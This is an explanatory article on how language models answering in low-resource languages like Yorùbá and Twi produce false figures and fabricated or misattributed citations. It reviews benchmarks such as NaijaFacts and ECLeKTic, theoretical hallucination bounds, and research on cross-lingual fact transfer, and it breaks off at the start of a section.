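# Truthfulness and invented citations when AI models answer in languages with little online text

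## How a model answers a question in a language with little text

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer factual questions in a hundred or more languages. Many of those languages have little text online, so models have less to learn from and their search tools have less to search. An answer in such a language can be false, and the cited source may not exist or may not contain what the answer claims.

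Suppose a user asks an assistant in Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's three major languages, for the country's total fertility rate in 2023 and a source. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at every age from 15 to 49, she gave birth at that year's rate for women of that age. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about Nigerian official statistics, uses the same question as its opening illustration. The question is a good example because its answer is one short number, which takes hardly any Yorùbá to write.

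Several things can come back:

- The right figure, with a link to the survey report that contains it.
- A wrong figure, in fluent Yorùbá. A wrong number looks just like a right one.
- The right figure, which the model took from English text that the answer never mentions.
- A figure credited to a Nigerian report that does not exist, complete with a believable title, agency and year.
- A statement that the model does not have the figure, or has no source for it. Researchers call this abstention.

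Some of these can occur together, since an invented report can stand beside a right number as easily as a wrong one.

Identifying the right figure takes some care, because a household survey and an international agency's estimate can differ for the same country and year. Afolabi and colleagues found such disagreements when they extended their questions to all 54 African countries, so they tied each indicator to a single data source. A user who gets a number without a source cannot tell which series it belongs to, and so cannot easily show that it is wrong.

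### How little text there is

A low-resource language is a language with little digital text available for training or search, however many people speak it. Yorùbá is low-resource despite its many speakers. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts its native speakers at over 35 million, and *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, puts all its speakers at over 50 million. *NaijaNLP* also describes substantial literature in Nigeria's major languages that nobody has digitised, which leaves it unavailable to language models.

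Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away, is the usual source for measuring how much text a language has on the web. Developers build much of their training text from these copies. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills in 30 languages, lists each language's share of the pages in a crawl from March 2026. The table shows some of those shares alongside numbers of speakers and Wikipedia's article counts for December 2026. Yorùbá and Twi, a language of Ghana, are not among the 30. Their speaker numbers come from *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for ten African languages.

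| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 7,274,000 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 604,000 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 60,700 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 11,400 |
| Yorùbá | 46 | not listed | 41,400 |
| Twi | 9 | not listed | 4,700 |

Icelandic has about a thousandth as many web pages as English. With only 370,000 speakers, it has more pages per speaker than English, but a model learns from the total, which is small. Icelandic therefore belongs in the same discussion as Yorùbá. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, has few pages both in total and per speaker. It has 35 times as many speakers as Icelandic and less than a tenth as many pages. Widely spoken languages can be underrepresented too. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Arabic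 accounts for 4.1% of the world's speakers and 0.7% of crawled pages, while English accounts for 18.5% of speakers and 42.1% of pages.

*AfrIFact* lists 239 megabytes of Yorùbá text and 25 megabytes of Twi in MADLAD-400, a collection of filtered web text that developers use for training. A novel is about half a megabyte, so this is equivalent to a few hundred novels in Yorùbá and about fifty in Twi. Yorùbá has 46 million speakers, so the collection has roughly five characters of Yorùbá text per speaker.

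Yorùbá is better placed than most African languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) grouped the continent's languages by supply of web text, quality of machine translation into them, number of speakers and whether there is a national AI policy. They put Yorùbá in the top group, which contains fifteen of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a training collection of over four billion documents that excludes English, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%.

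All of these counts are imperfect. Common Crawl labels pages with an automatic detector that can identify only 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak, and its published shares count only each page's main language. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Common Crawl also acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, so the web as a whole may be somewhat less dominated by English than the table suggests. Bots and machine translation have inflated the article counts of some small Wikipedia editions. Editor numbers are harder to inflate this way, and they differ even more between editions. The English edition has about 252,000 active users, the Yorùbá edition 69 and the Twi edition 21.

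"Low-resource" seems best treated as a matter of degree, because there is no agreed threshold for it. Burkert and colleagues sort their 30 languages into three tiers based on institutional backing, digital support and share of crawled web text, and they concede that other boundaries would also be reasonable. They place Icelandic in the middle tier. Tagalog is in the lowest despite having about 80 million speakers, because people in the Philippines do so much of their online writing in English.

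### Two routes to an answer

An assistant can produce the fertility rate either from stored knowledge, meaning facts that a model can produce from its weights without searching, or through retrieval-augmented generation. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search fetches documents, software places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model receives long stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. When many documents repeat a fact, these shifts add up, so that after the words "the capital of Nigeria is", the model gives nearly all the probability to "Abuja". But training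 doesn't produce a list of facts that anyone could look up, or a record of which document taught which fact.

When the question arrives, the model runs the same calculation on it, picks a token, adds that token to the text and calculates again. For a question *x*, the probability of an answer consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

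No factor in this product represents whether the answer is true or what its source is. If the training text contained the Nigerian rate often enough, the model will probably write the right digits. If it did not, the probability is spread over several believable digits, and the model may well write one of them anyway. Developers can train a model to write that it does not know, but a believable number may still be more probable.

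The model generates citations from stored knowledge in the same way, writing the name of an agency, then a title, then a year, one token at a time. "National Population Commission", followed by a few words about a 2023 survey, is a likely string of tokens whether or not such a report exists.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds some machinery in front of this:

1. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries. It may keep them in Yorùbá, translate them into English, or do both.
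2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. Software copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes its answer in Yorùbá, token by token as before, and attaches links to the pages it is supposed to rest on.

When the retrieved passages contain the survey's figure, the model is very likely to copy it. But it can still write a number from its weights and attach a link to whatever page the search returned. Links under an answer are therefore decent evidence that a search took place, but much weaker evidence that the answer came from the search results. A reference in plain text, with no link, could come from the search results or the model's weights.

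A shortage of text leaves a model less to learn from and fewer pages to find in a search. The format of the fertility rate may add a further difficulty. Afolabi and colleagues note that every Nigerian figure in their set is public, but that the figures are in the tables of PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. They suggest that this is why models barely learn some figures that are openly available. If this plausible conjecture is right, a search that can open the report and read its tables should help more than additional ordinary web pages.

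The report the figure comes from is also in English, as Nigeria's official statistics generally are. So even an assistant that does everything well will usually give its Yorùbá reader a number from an English document.

### Whether it is true, and where it came from

For the fertility question, the word "reliable" covers three properties, and an answer can have any one of them without having all three.

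Factuality is whether a statement is true. Attribution is whether the cited source exists and supports the statement. Disclosure is whether the answer tells the reader where its content came from, including telling a Yorùbá reader that it came from English text.

Suppose the assistant gives the correct rate but credits it to a survey that no agency ever ran. The statement is true, but the attribution is false. If the assistant instead finds a misprinted rate on an English newspaper page, repeats it in Yorùbá, links to the page and mentions that it is in English, the attribution and disclosure are correct but the rate is false. In a third case, the assistant takes the correct rate from the English survey report but cites a Yorùbá news page that happens to carry the same number. The rate is true and the cited page supports it, but the reader is misled about where the assistant got it. This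 third case involves an undisclosed English source, which is English text, fetched or learned in training, that the assistant uses for an answer in another language without mentioning it.

Attribution can fail in two ways, which need different checks. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work, law, case or page that does not exist, and searching a catalogue or the agency's website will often expose it. Misattribution is a citation to a real source that does not contain what the answer claims. Someone has to read the source to catch it, so a Yorùbá speaker who does not read English cannot check an English source. The common term "hallucination" covers both false statements and statements that their source does not support, so it is of little use unless the writer specifies which is meant.

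It is reasonable for a model to draw on English sources, because the Nigerian figures are in English and refusing to use them would mostly leave Yorùbá speakers without an answer. Disclosing the source helps those speakers judge the answer. A reader who learns that the number comes from an English report can ask someone to check the passage and can allow for possible translation errors.

Disclosure is harder on the stored-knowledge route, because the model has no record of the documents it learned a fact from. It can accurately disclose only that the figure comes from training and that it consulted no document. Outsiders have trouble checking disclosure on either route. They can compare a number with the official table and open a link, but they usually can't see what the search fetched or what the model used.

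A model that declines to answer a question about Nigeria's fertility rate has made no claim that could be true or false and given no source to check. Afolabi and colleagues have their grader mark a refusal as incorrect, just like a wrong number. That makes sense for measuring what models can answer, but less sense for measuring how often they mislead people, since a user who hears "I don't know" can look elsewhere, while a user with a wrong number probably won't. A model can also partly abstain by giving the rate and saying that it has no source for it.

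## Missing facts and weak language skills as separate causes of error

No rule gives Nigeria's fertility rate for 2023, so a model can state it reliably only if its training text did, and probably more than once. By contrast, a model can calculate 17 × 23 without having seen that problem. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts like the fertility rate arbitrary. They proved that a model that has learned the statistics of its training text well will produce false versions of such facts at a certain minimum rate, even if everything in the text is true.

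The minimum depends on how many facts the training text states exactly once. Suppose the text contains *N* statements of fact, counting repeats, and someone removes one at random. The chance that the removed fact appears nowhere else in the text is the number of facts stated exactly once, divided by *N*. A new statement resembles the removed one, so the same fraction estimates how often new text will state a fact missing from the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

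Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, connects this estimate to errors. Training pushes a model to give each group of statements about as much probability as that group has in real text. If a fifth of the facts in new text are absent from the training text, a calibrated model must give about a fifth of its probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods, because far more unseen statements are false than true and nothing in the training text separates the two. In Kalai and Vempala's bound, the rate of false statements is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration, minus two terms that are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training text is large.

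That version covered a model generating text without a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and to models that sometimes answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of question-and-answer pairs in the training text, *s* is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by *N*, and *m* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. Miscalibration, *δ*, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers and the share of the training text that those answers make up. The bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate barely exceeds *s*.

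As an example with invented numbers, suppose the training text answers questions about official statistics 100 million times. Figures that occur at least twice, such as the population of the United States, make up 80 million of these answers, and figures that occur once make up the other 20 million, so *s* is 0.20. If every question has at least 200 plausible wrong answers, 2/*m* is at most 0.01, and the term in *N* is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model will then get at least 17.5% of such questions wrong. With 10,000 answers instead of 100 million, the term in *N* would be 0.90, and the theorem would not guarantee any minimum error rate.

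The 17.5% is an average over questions that come up as often as their subjects appear in the training text. Facts that appear only once in that text are a proxy for facts it never stated, and the forced errors occur on those unstated facts. Someone who asks disproportionately about them will see many more errors than the average.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how facts that appear only once in training affect the rate of false statements. They used very simple models that predict each item in a statement from the one before it, trained them on 10,000 statements about films, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the share of false statements did not reach 100%.

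The proofs rest on several assumptions, and Nigerian statistics fit some of them better than others:

- Everything in the training text is true. Real text contains mistakes, which would add to the errors.
- Falsehoods far outnumber facts. A fertility rate to one decimal place has only a few dozen wrong values that anyone would believe, so the bound is a little weaker for it than for, say, a birthday.
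- The training text gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true. This is only partly right for a fertility rate, because earlier surveys and neighbouring countries narrow the range. A model can guess close to the figure, and will sometimes hit it.
- The model is calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its probabilities no longer match the training text.

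Because the result assumes calibration, it applies to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. In later training, developers can give up some calibration to make the models abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues think this happens too little because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing never lowers a model's score.

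Kalai and Vempala allow many wordings to express one fact, so how their bound applies to Yorùbá depends on what counts as the same fact. If a model learns a Yorùbá sentence and an English sentence as two wordings of one fact, then a figure that occurs once in Yorùbá and a thousand times in English counts as common, and the bound does not imply errors on it. If the model learns them separately, the Yorùbá version remains rare. Real models seem to fall between these two cases, since earlier work reviewed in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found only limited sharing of facts between languages.

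### Changing the country and the language separately

A wrong answer to a Yorùbá question about Nigeria could have two causes. The knowledge effect is the accuracy lost because the model doesn't know the fact in any language, while the language effect is the accuracy lost because the model handles the question's language less well. A test that asks about Nigeria only in Yorùbá could not separate these effects.

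Afolabi and colleagues built NaijaFacts to distinguish errors caused by missing facts from those caused by weak language skills. Native speakers and statistics experts from Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, mostly about population and health, and translated them into English. The researchers then adapted each question to the United Kingdom and the United States, using those countries' official statistics for the answers. Each of eight models answered the resulting 1,500 questions from stored knowledge, without a search. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, judged the answers. The table gives the average percentage correct.

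| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In the English row, models score about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Weak Yorùbá cannot explain that gap, because the language is the same across the row. Comparing languages within one column keeps the facts fixed. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowers scores by 22 points on the UK and 24 on the US, where the models have evidently learned many of the figures, but by 9 on Nigeria.

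Afolabi and colleagues compare the 30 points with the 9 and conclude that the knowledge effect dominates. That seems right about the direction but overstates the difference. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers accuracy by a similar proportion for all three countries. The models keep 56% of their English accuracy on questions about Nigeria and the UK, and 53% on questions about the US. The loss on Nigeria is small in points only because the models' English accuracy on it was already low.

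A fairer comparison measures both effects from the same starting point. For an English question about the UK or US, switching the country to Nigeria lowers the score by 30 points, and switching the language to Yorùbá lowers it by about 23. For a Yorùbá question about Nigeria, switching to English raises the score by 9 points, while learning Nigerian statistics as thoroughly as British ones would raise it by 16. Missing knowledge has the larger effect in both cases, but by less than a factor of two.

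The averages also do not show how much the models differ. In English, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 score 66 to 79% on questions about the UK and US, but only 28 or 29% on questions about Nigeria. In Yorùbá they still score 19 to 24% on Nigeria. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answer the UK and US questions in the four Nigerian languages, their accuracy ranges from 6 points below their English scores to 3 points above. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lose 28 to 32 points on the same questions, about two-thirds of their English scores. The strongest models therefore struggle mainly with facts about Nigeria, and the language effect in the table comes largely from the weaker models.

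Small differences between individual models deserve little weight. A score of 28% on 100 questions would have a margin of error of about nine points either way even if the questions were independent, which they are not.

### What the scores leave open

Refusals count as incorrect, so with accuracy of 11% in Yorùbá, the other 89% is an unknown mixture of wrong numbers and refusals. The instructions were to reply with only the answer, which probably discouraged refusals. Still, if some models refuse more often in Yorùbá than in English, part of the measured language effect is due to caution.

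The Nigerian questions also depend heavily on one document, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, which supplies 81 of the 100 answers. A model that had learned that report's tables could have answered most of the set. On those 81 questions, the models averaged 8.6% correct across the five languages. They averaged 59.8% on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what TFR stands for, and those eleven questions account for roughly two-fifths of all the correct answers about Nigeria. A model may thus be able to explain in Yorùbá what a total fertility rate is without knowing Nigeria's rate.

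The survey's final report came out only in 2025, and some of the models may have finished training too early to learn much from it. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models scored no better on questions about the 2006 census, at 9.2%. But only three questions draw on that census, too few to rule the explanation out.

In a further experiment, the questions stayed in the Nigerian languages but the models were told to answer in English. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and half a point for Pidgin, and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo. Because the models still had to understand the questions, this result doesn't support Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that a model which fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact. It does suggest that writing the answer in Yorùbá is a minor difficulty, as expected when most answers are numbers. Putting the question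 itself into English raises accuracy by 8.9 points, so misreading the Yorùbá question or failing to recall the fact when asked in Yorùbá must account for about 7 of those points.

For example, one question in the set asks for the age range of the women interviewed in the 2024 survey, which is 15 to 49. All eight models got it right in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. At least four models could produce the answer but missed it only because of the language.

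Even a wrong answer in English doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article text leading up to a fact, then either let it continue the text or asked it about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 95 to 98% of the facts this way. But when they had to answer plain questions without working through intermediate steps, they failed on a quarter to a third of the facts.

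Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 85% of the facts it had stored from the most visited pages and 63% of those from the least visited. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they had not recalled directly.

Some of the 30-point gap between Nigeria and the other two countries may therefore come from figures that models have stored but cannot retrieve. The share is hard to estimate because survey tables in a PDF are very different from Wikipedia prose. Running the same check on the Nigerian survey report, with the text up to each number as the prompt, would help measure it. The result would affect the choice of remedy, since more training text does little to fix errors about facts already in the weights.

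Afolabi and colleagues also argue that a country's prominence online cannot explain the deficit, because models do equally well on the US and the UK although the US is far more prominent. This is weak evidence. Even if models make errors because some facts are rare in the training text, they should do equally well on these two countries, since statistics about both occur many times and further repetition matters little once a fact is common. The comparison provides little evidence about a country whose figures may occur once or never.

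#### Models adapted to Nigerian languages

Two of the eight models are small and were trained further on African languages. Awarri Technologies and Nigerian government bodies developed N-ATLaS, and Jacaranda Health developed AfroLlama-V1. Both start from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. On the Nigerian questions, N-ATLaS scores 15% in English and 8% in Yorùbá, and AfroLlama-V1 scores 11% and 5%.

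Training a model to write a language well clearly does not fill in the country's statistics. N-ATLaS received about 200,000 training examples in Igbo, as many as in Hausa and Yorùbá, and its developers' own evaluators rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. It nevertheless gets 6% in Igbo, its lowest score. (AfroLlama-V1, which had no Igbo training, gets none right.)

Afolabi and colleagues say that the adaptation also failed to protect the models from losing accuracy in Nigerian languages. Their results can't show this, because they did not test the original Llama 3 for comparison. The adaptation may even have helped. N-ATLaS answered 8 of 100 Nigerian questions correctly in Yorùbá, while Qwen3 answered 5 and Mistral Large 3 answered 2, although those models have about 30 and 80 times as many weights. This is weak evidence, because the differences are only three and six answers.

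### Why the kind of fact matters

To see whether Nigeria is unusual, Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries. It got 98% right on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. Software took the statistics directly from databases of the World Bank and of the programme behind the health surveys, so this result does not depend on one Nigerian report, though it covers only one model and one language. Across all three kinds of question, scores ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36%.

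Rarity is a natural explanation. Kalai and Vempala show that their bound applies separately to each kind of fact, based on the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. The name of a capital or a president appears in a huge number of documents, whereas an infant mortality rate may appear in one table and a few news stories. But this is an inference from how such facts usually circulate, since Afolabi and colleagues did not count how often the figures occur in the models' training text.

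Numerical questions are also hard in themselves, even when they are about the United States. *LocalBench* (2025) contains 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, and Afolabi and colleagues cite its results as 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. This difficulty helps to explain why results for statistics are so far below those for politics and culture, but it can't explain why models do worse on Nigerian numbers than on British ones.

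Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Afri-MCQA* that weak language understanding is the main limitation, which looks like the opposite conclusion about which effect is larger. For the study, native speakers of 15 African languages wrote roughly 500 questions per language about pictures of everyday culture, each in English and in their own language.

The proportional loss in NaijaFacts suggests how both findings could be true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model keeps 55% of its English accuracy when asked in Yorùbá. If it answers 90% of a set of cultural questions correctly in English, it loses 10 points to missing facts and about 40 to weak Yorùbá. If it answers 20% of a set of questions about statistics correctly in English, it loses 80 points to missing facts and 9 to weak Yorùbá. The same language weakness then causes most of the errors on the cultural questions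 but few of those on the statistics. Afolabi and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

This is probably only part of the explanation, because the two teams use similar names for different measurements. Tonja and colleagues define the cultural knowledge gap as English accuracy minus African-language accuracy on the cultural questions, and it runs from 2 to 20 points. Their language understanding gap is the same subtraction on two other tests, one of general knowledge and one of whether one sentence follows from another, and it runs from 11 to 47 points. Both are language effects in the terms used here. The study has no matching questions about another country, so it cannot measure a knowledge effect the way NaijaFacts does. It does show that asking in an African language lowers accuracy less on the cultural questions than on the other two tests.

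Its Yorùbá scores resemble those in NaijaFacts. When models had to write their own answers rather than pick from a list, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44% right in English and 46% in Yorùbá. Gemma 3, a much weaker model, got 18% in English but only 6% in Yorùbá. Gemini's errors had little to do with Yorùbá, though some may have come from misreading the picture. Its score of 44% in English also casts doubt on the idea that models largely know everyday African culture. The culture questions that Claude Opus 5 answered well covered things like famous landmarks, which are much easier to find in English text than the name of a local dish.

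For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, including Yorùbá and Twi, mostly from school and professional exams, and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. On questions about a particular region, all four commercial models they tested scored 4 to 10 points higher in the original language than in English. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did better in English. A local language can evidently help a strong model, perhaps because it matches the text from which the model learned the fact. Machine translation may also have damaged some of the English questions, which would produce the same pattern.

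Romanou and colleagues also looked for regional questions on which the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. These make up 13.6% of the total, and among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria have the highest shares. Since a multiple-choice test only requires a model to recognise the answer, failure in both languages is better evidence of a missing fact than a wrong number in NaijaFacts is. However, some of these questions may have mistakes in their answer keys, which could produce the same result.

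## How facts learned in English reach other languages

A model may learn Nigeria's fertility rate from English text and still fail to give it when asked in Yorùbá. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a model uses a fact learned in one language to answer in another. Answers in Twi depend heavily on transfer, because about fifty novels' worth of Twi text cannot contain much of what people ask about.

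Suppose a model has seen the rate only in English, and a user asks for it in Twi with search turned off. The process seems to go roughly as follows:

1. Software cuts the question into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.
2. The vectors pass through dozens of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, based on the tokens up to that point. The early layers mostly assemble pieces of words into words and phrases.
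3. If the vectors now resemble those that the English question would have produced, the middle layers treat them in the same way, and the weights that English text shaped can supply the figure.
4. The last layers turn the result into tokens of the answer's language.

A model can answer in Twi with a fact it learned in English, even if none of its Twi training text contains that fact. But it needs enough Twi text for training to bring its vectors for Twi words close to those for their English equivalents, and a small collection may not be enough.

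When a model answers in another language using facts learned from English text, that text is an undisclosed source of the answer. Neither the user nor the model can identify it, because the model's weights do not record which documents the facts came from.

### Reading the middle layers as words

Much of the evidence for this account comes from a technique called the logit lens. After the last layer, a model multiplies its vector *h* by a large matrix *U*, which gives a score *z*ₜ for every token *t* in its vocabulary. The probability of each token is proportional to *e* raised to the power *z*ₜ. Vectors have the same number of entries in every layer, so a researcher can also apply *U* to a vector from the middle of the model and see which token scores highest.

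Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was about 90% English. One task was to translate single words, such as the French "fleur", into Chinese. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nothing recognisable in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most likely word was usually the English one, such as "flower", and the Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers.

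Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts that belong to no language but lie nearer to English words than to others, because the model was trained on so much English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back, since most of the content of the middle vectors lay in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next word, and the lens cannot detect those directions.

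Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the model's layers before the word itself did. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2, a model trained mainly on English, and for 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while words such as "the" and "and" seldom did in Aya and Llama 3.1.

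Schut and colleagues also added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to the models' middle layers and counted how often the models then wrote about that topic. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, the two should have worked about equally well. This is better evidence than the lens alone because it shows that the English-like directions affect the output.

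Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) emphasizes what languages share. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can match to a concept) responded to smallness and oppositeness in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also describes shared processing followed by language-specific final layers. Changing a small set of features in those layers was enough to switch the language of the output.

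In all of these studies, the middle layers handle meaning in a form that several languages share, and the last layers put it into words. The studies differ on how close that form is to English. Part of the difference comes from the lens, which can only return tokens, so even a concept that belongs to no language shows up as the nearest word. Part of it probably comes from the models, as the gap between Gemma and Aya suggests. All of the results are consistent with a shared form that leans towards English, more in some models than in others.

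None of this shows that facts learned in one language reach others. A model can learn the opposite of "small" from the training text of any large language. Schut and colleagues did test facts, and found that models process capital cities in similar layers whatever the language. But "Ottawa" also appears in French and German text, so the models may have learned it separately in each language. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, an older study, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) examined mBERT, an early model trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. A question about where William Pitt the Younger worked activated similar parts of the model in English and German, but a different set in Indonesian and Malay. A model can therefore store the same fact more than once. mBERT also got some facts right in languages whose Wikipedia lacked them, but Zhao and colleagues concluded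 that only a fraction of these had transferred from other languages.

Newer models also write out reasoning before they answer. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) found that about 96% of the reasoning text of two Gemini models was in English, even when the models answered questions that translators had put into a dozen languages. The models did not first translate the whole question. Users often see only the answer, so someone who reads an answer in Yorùbá may not see the English reasoning behind it.

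### Asking about facts that one language has

Measuring transfer requires facts that appear in only one language in a model's training data. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 language editions and had at least 100 views in 2023. A model drafted a question from the opening of each article, and people checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known on the German web and had an article only in the German edition. The test, ECLeKTic, has 384 questions, which models must answer without a search.

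ECLeKTic has two scores. The overall score is the share of all cases in which the model is right both in the article's language and in the language of the question. The transfer score has the same numerator, but it counts only facts that the model got right in the article's language:

transfer score = cases right in both languages ÷ cases right in the article's language.

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score in 2025, 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. These scores imply that it could answer about 64 of every 100 questions in the original language and about 42 in a typical other language. GPT-4o had the best transfer score, 67.0%, and four small open models scored between 17% and 40%.

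The models had little trouble with the languages themselves. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original passage in the language it was written in, the overall score rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. Telling the model that it could use knowledge from other languages barely helped (35.3%), while naming the right language and the article's title raised the score to 47.4%. Some of the missing facts were therefore stored in the model's weights, but the model failed to retrieve them when the question was in another language.

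Sharing a script made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it had learned in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses Latin letters, but only 23.5% of the facts it had learned in Portuguese to Japanese. Yorùbá and Twi also use Latin letters, which may help them. But all 12 languages in the test have far more text than either, so the scores probably overstate how well facts transfer to Yorùbá and Twi.

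Bajpai and colleagues ran the test on twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

| Model | Right in the other languages | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
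| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |

The transfer score has a flaw. Imagine a model that answers a question correctly in half of its attempts, in German and in Hindi alike. Hindi puts it at no disadvantage, yet of the times it is right in German, it is right in Hindi only half the time, so its transfer score is 50%. Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times per language. If *s* is the share of correct attempts in the original language and *t* the share in the others, the two scores come to

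transfer = Σ*st* ÷ Σ*s* and adjusted = Σ*st* ÷ Σ*s*²,

with sums over all questions. When *t* equals *s* everywhere, the adjusted score is exactly 100%, while the transfer score falls short unless the model is always right or always wrong.

The transfer score rose by 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, but the adjusted score rose by only 3, which is within the margin of error. The newer model mainly recalls more facts in the original language, and its recall in other languages improves in proportion. Reasoning does seem to improve transfer itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash's adjusted score fell from 81.7% to 60.4% when reasoning was turned off.

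When Bajpai and colleagues split the models by the date their training text ends, the median adjusted score on ECLeKTic was 65% for the older group and 75% for the newer one, so their description of progress as stalled is too strong. The rise disappears only under a more elaborate grouping, in which some new models count as old. But recall clearly lags behind mathematics and academic reasoning, where recent models do almost as well in other languages as in English. The effect of script also appears only in recall, with adjusted scores of 79% between languages that share a script and 62% between those that do not.

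The first column of figures matters more than either ratio to someone who wants an answer. GPT-OSS 120B carries over a larger share of its English knowledge to other languages than Claude Opus 4.7 does, but still answers far fewer questions.

### Removing the facts from the Persian text

ECLeKTic assumes that if a fact has no article in Hindi, for example, the model did not see that fact in Hindi during training. But the fact may still occur elsewhere in the model's Hindi training text, and then a correct answer in Hindi involves no transfer. Researchers can rule this out only by controlling the training text, as *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* does.

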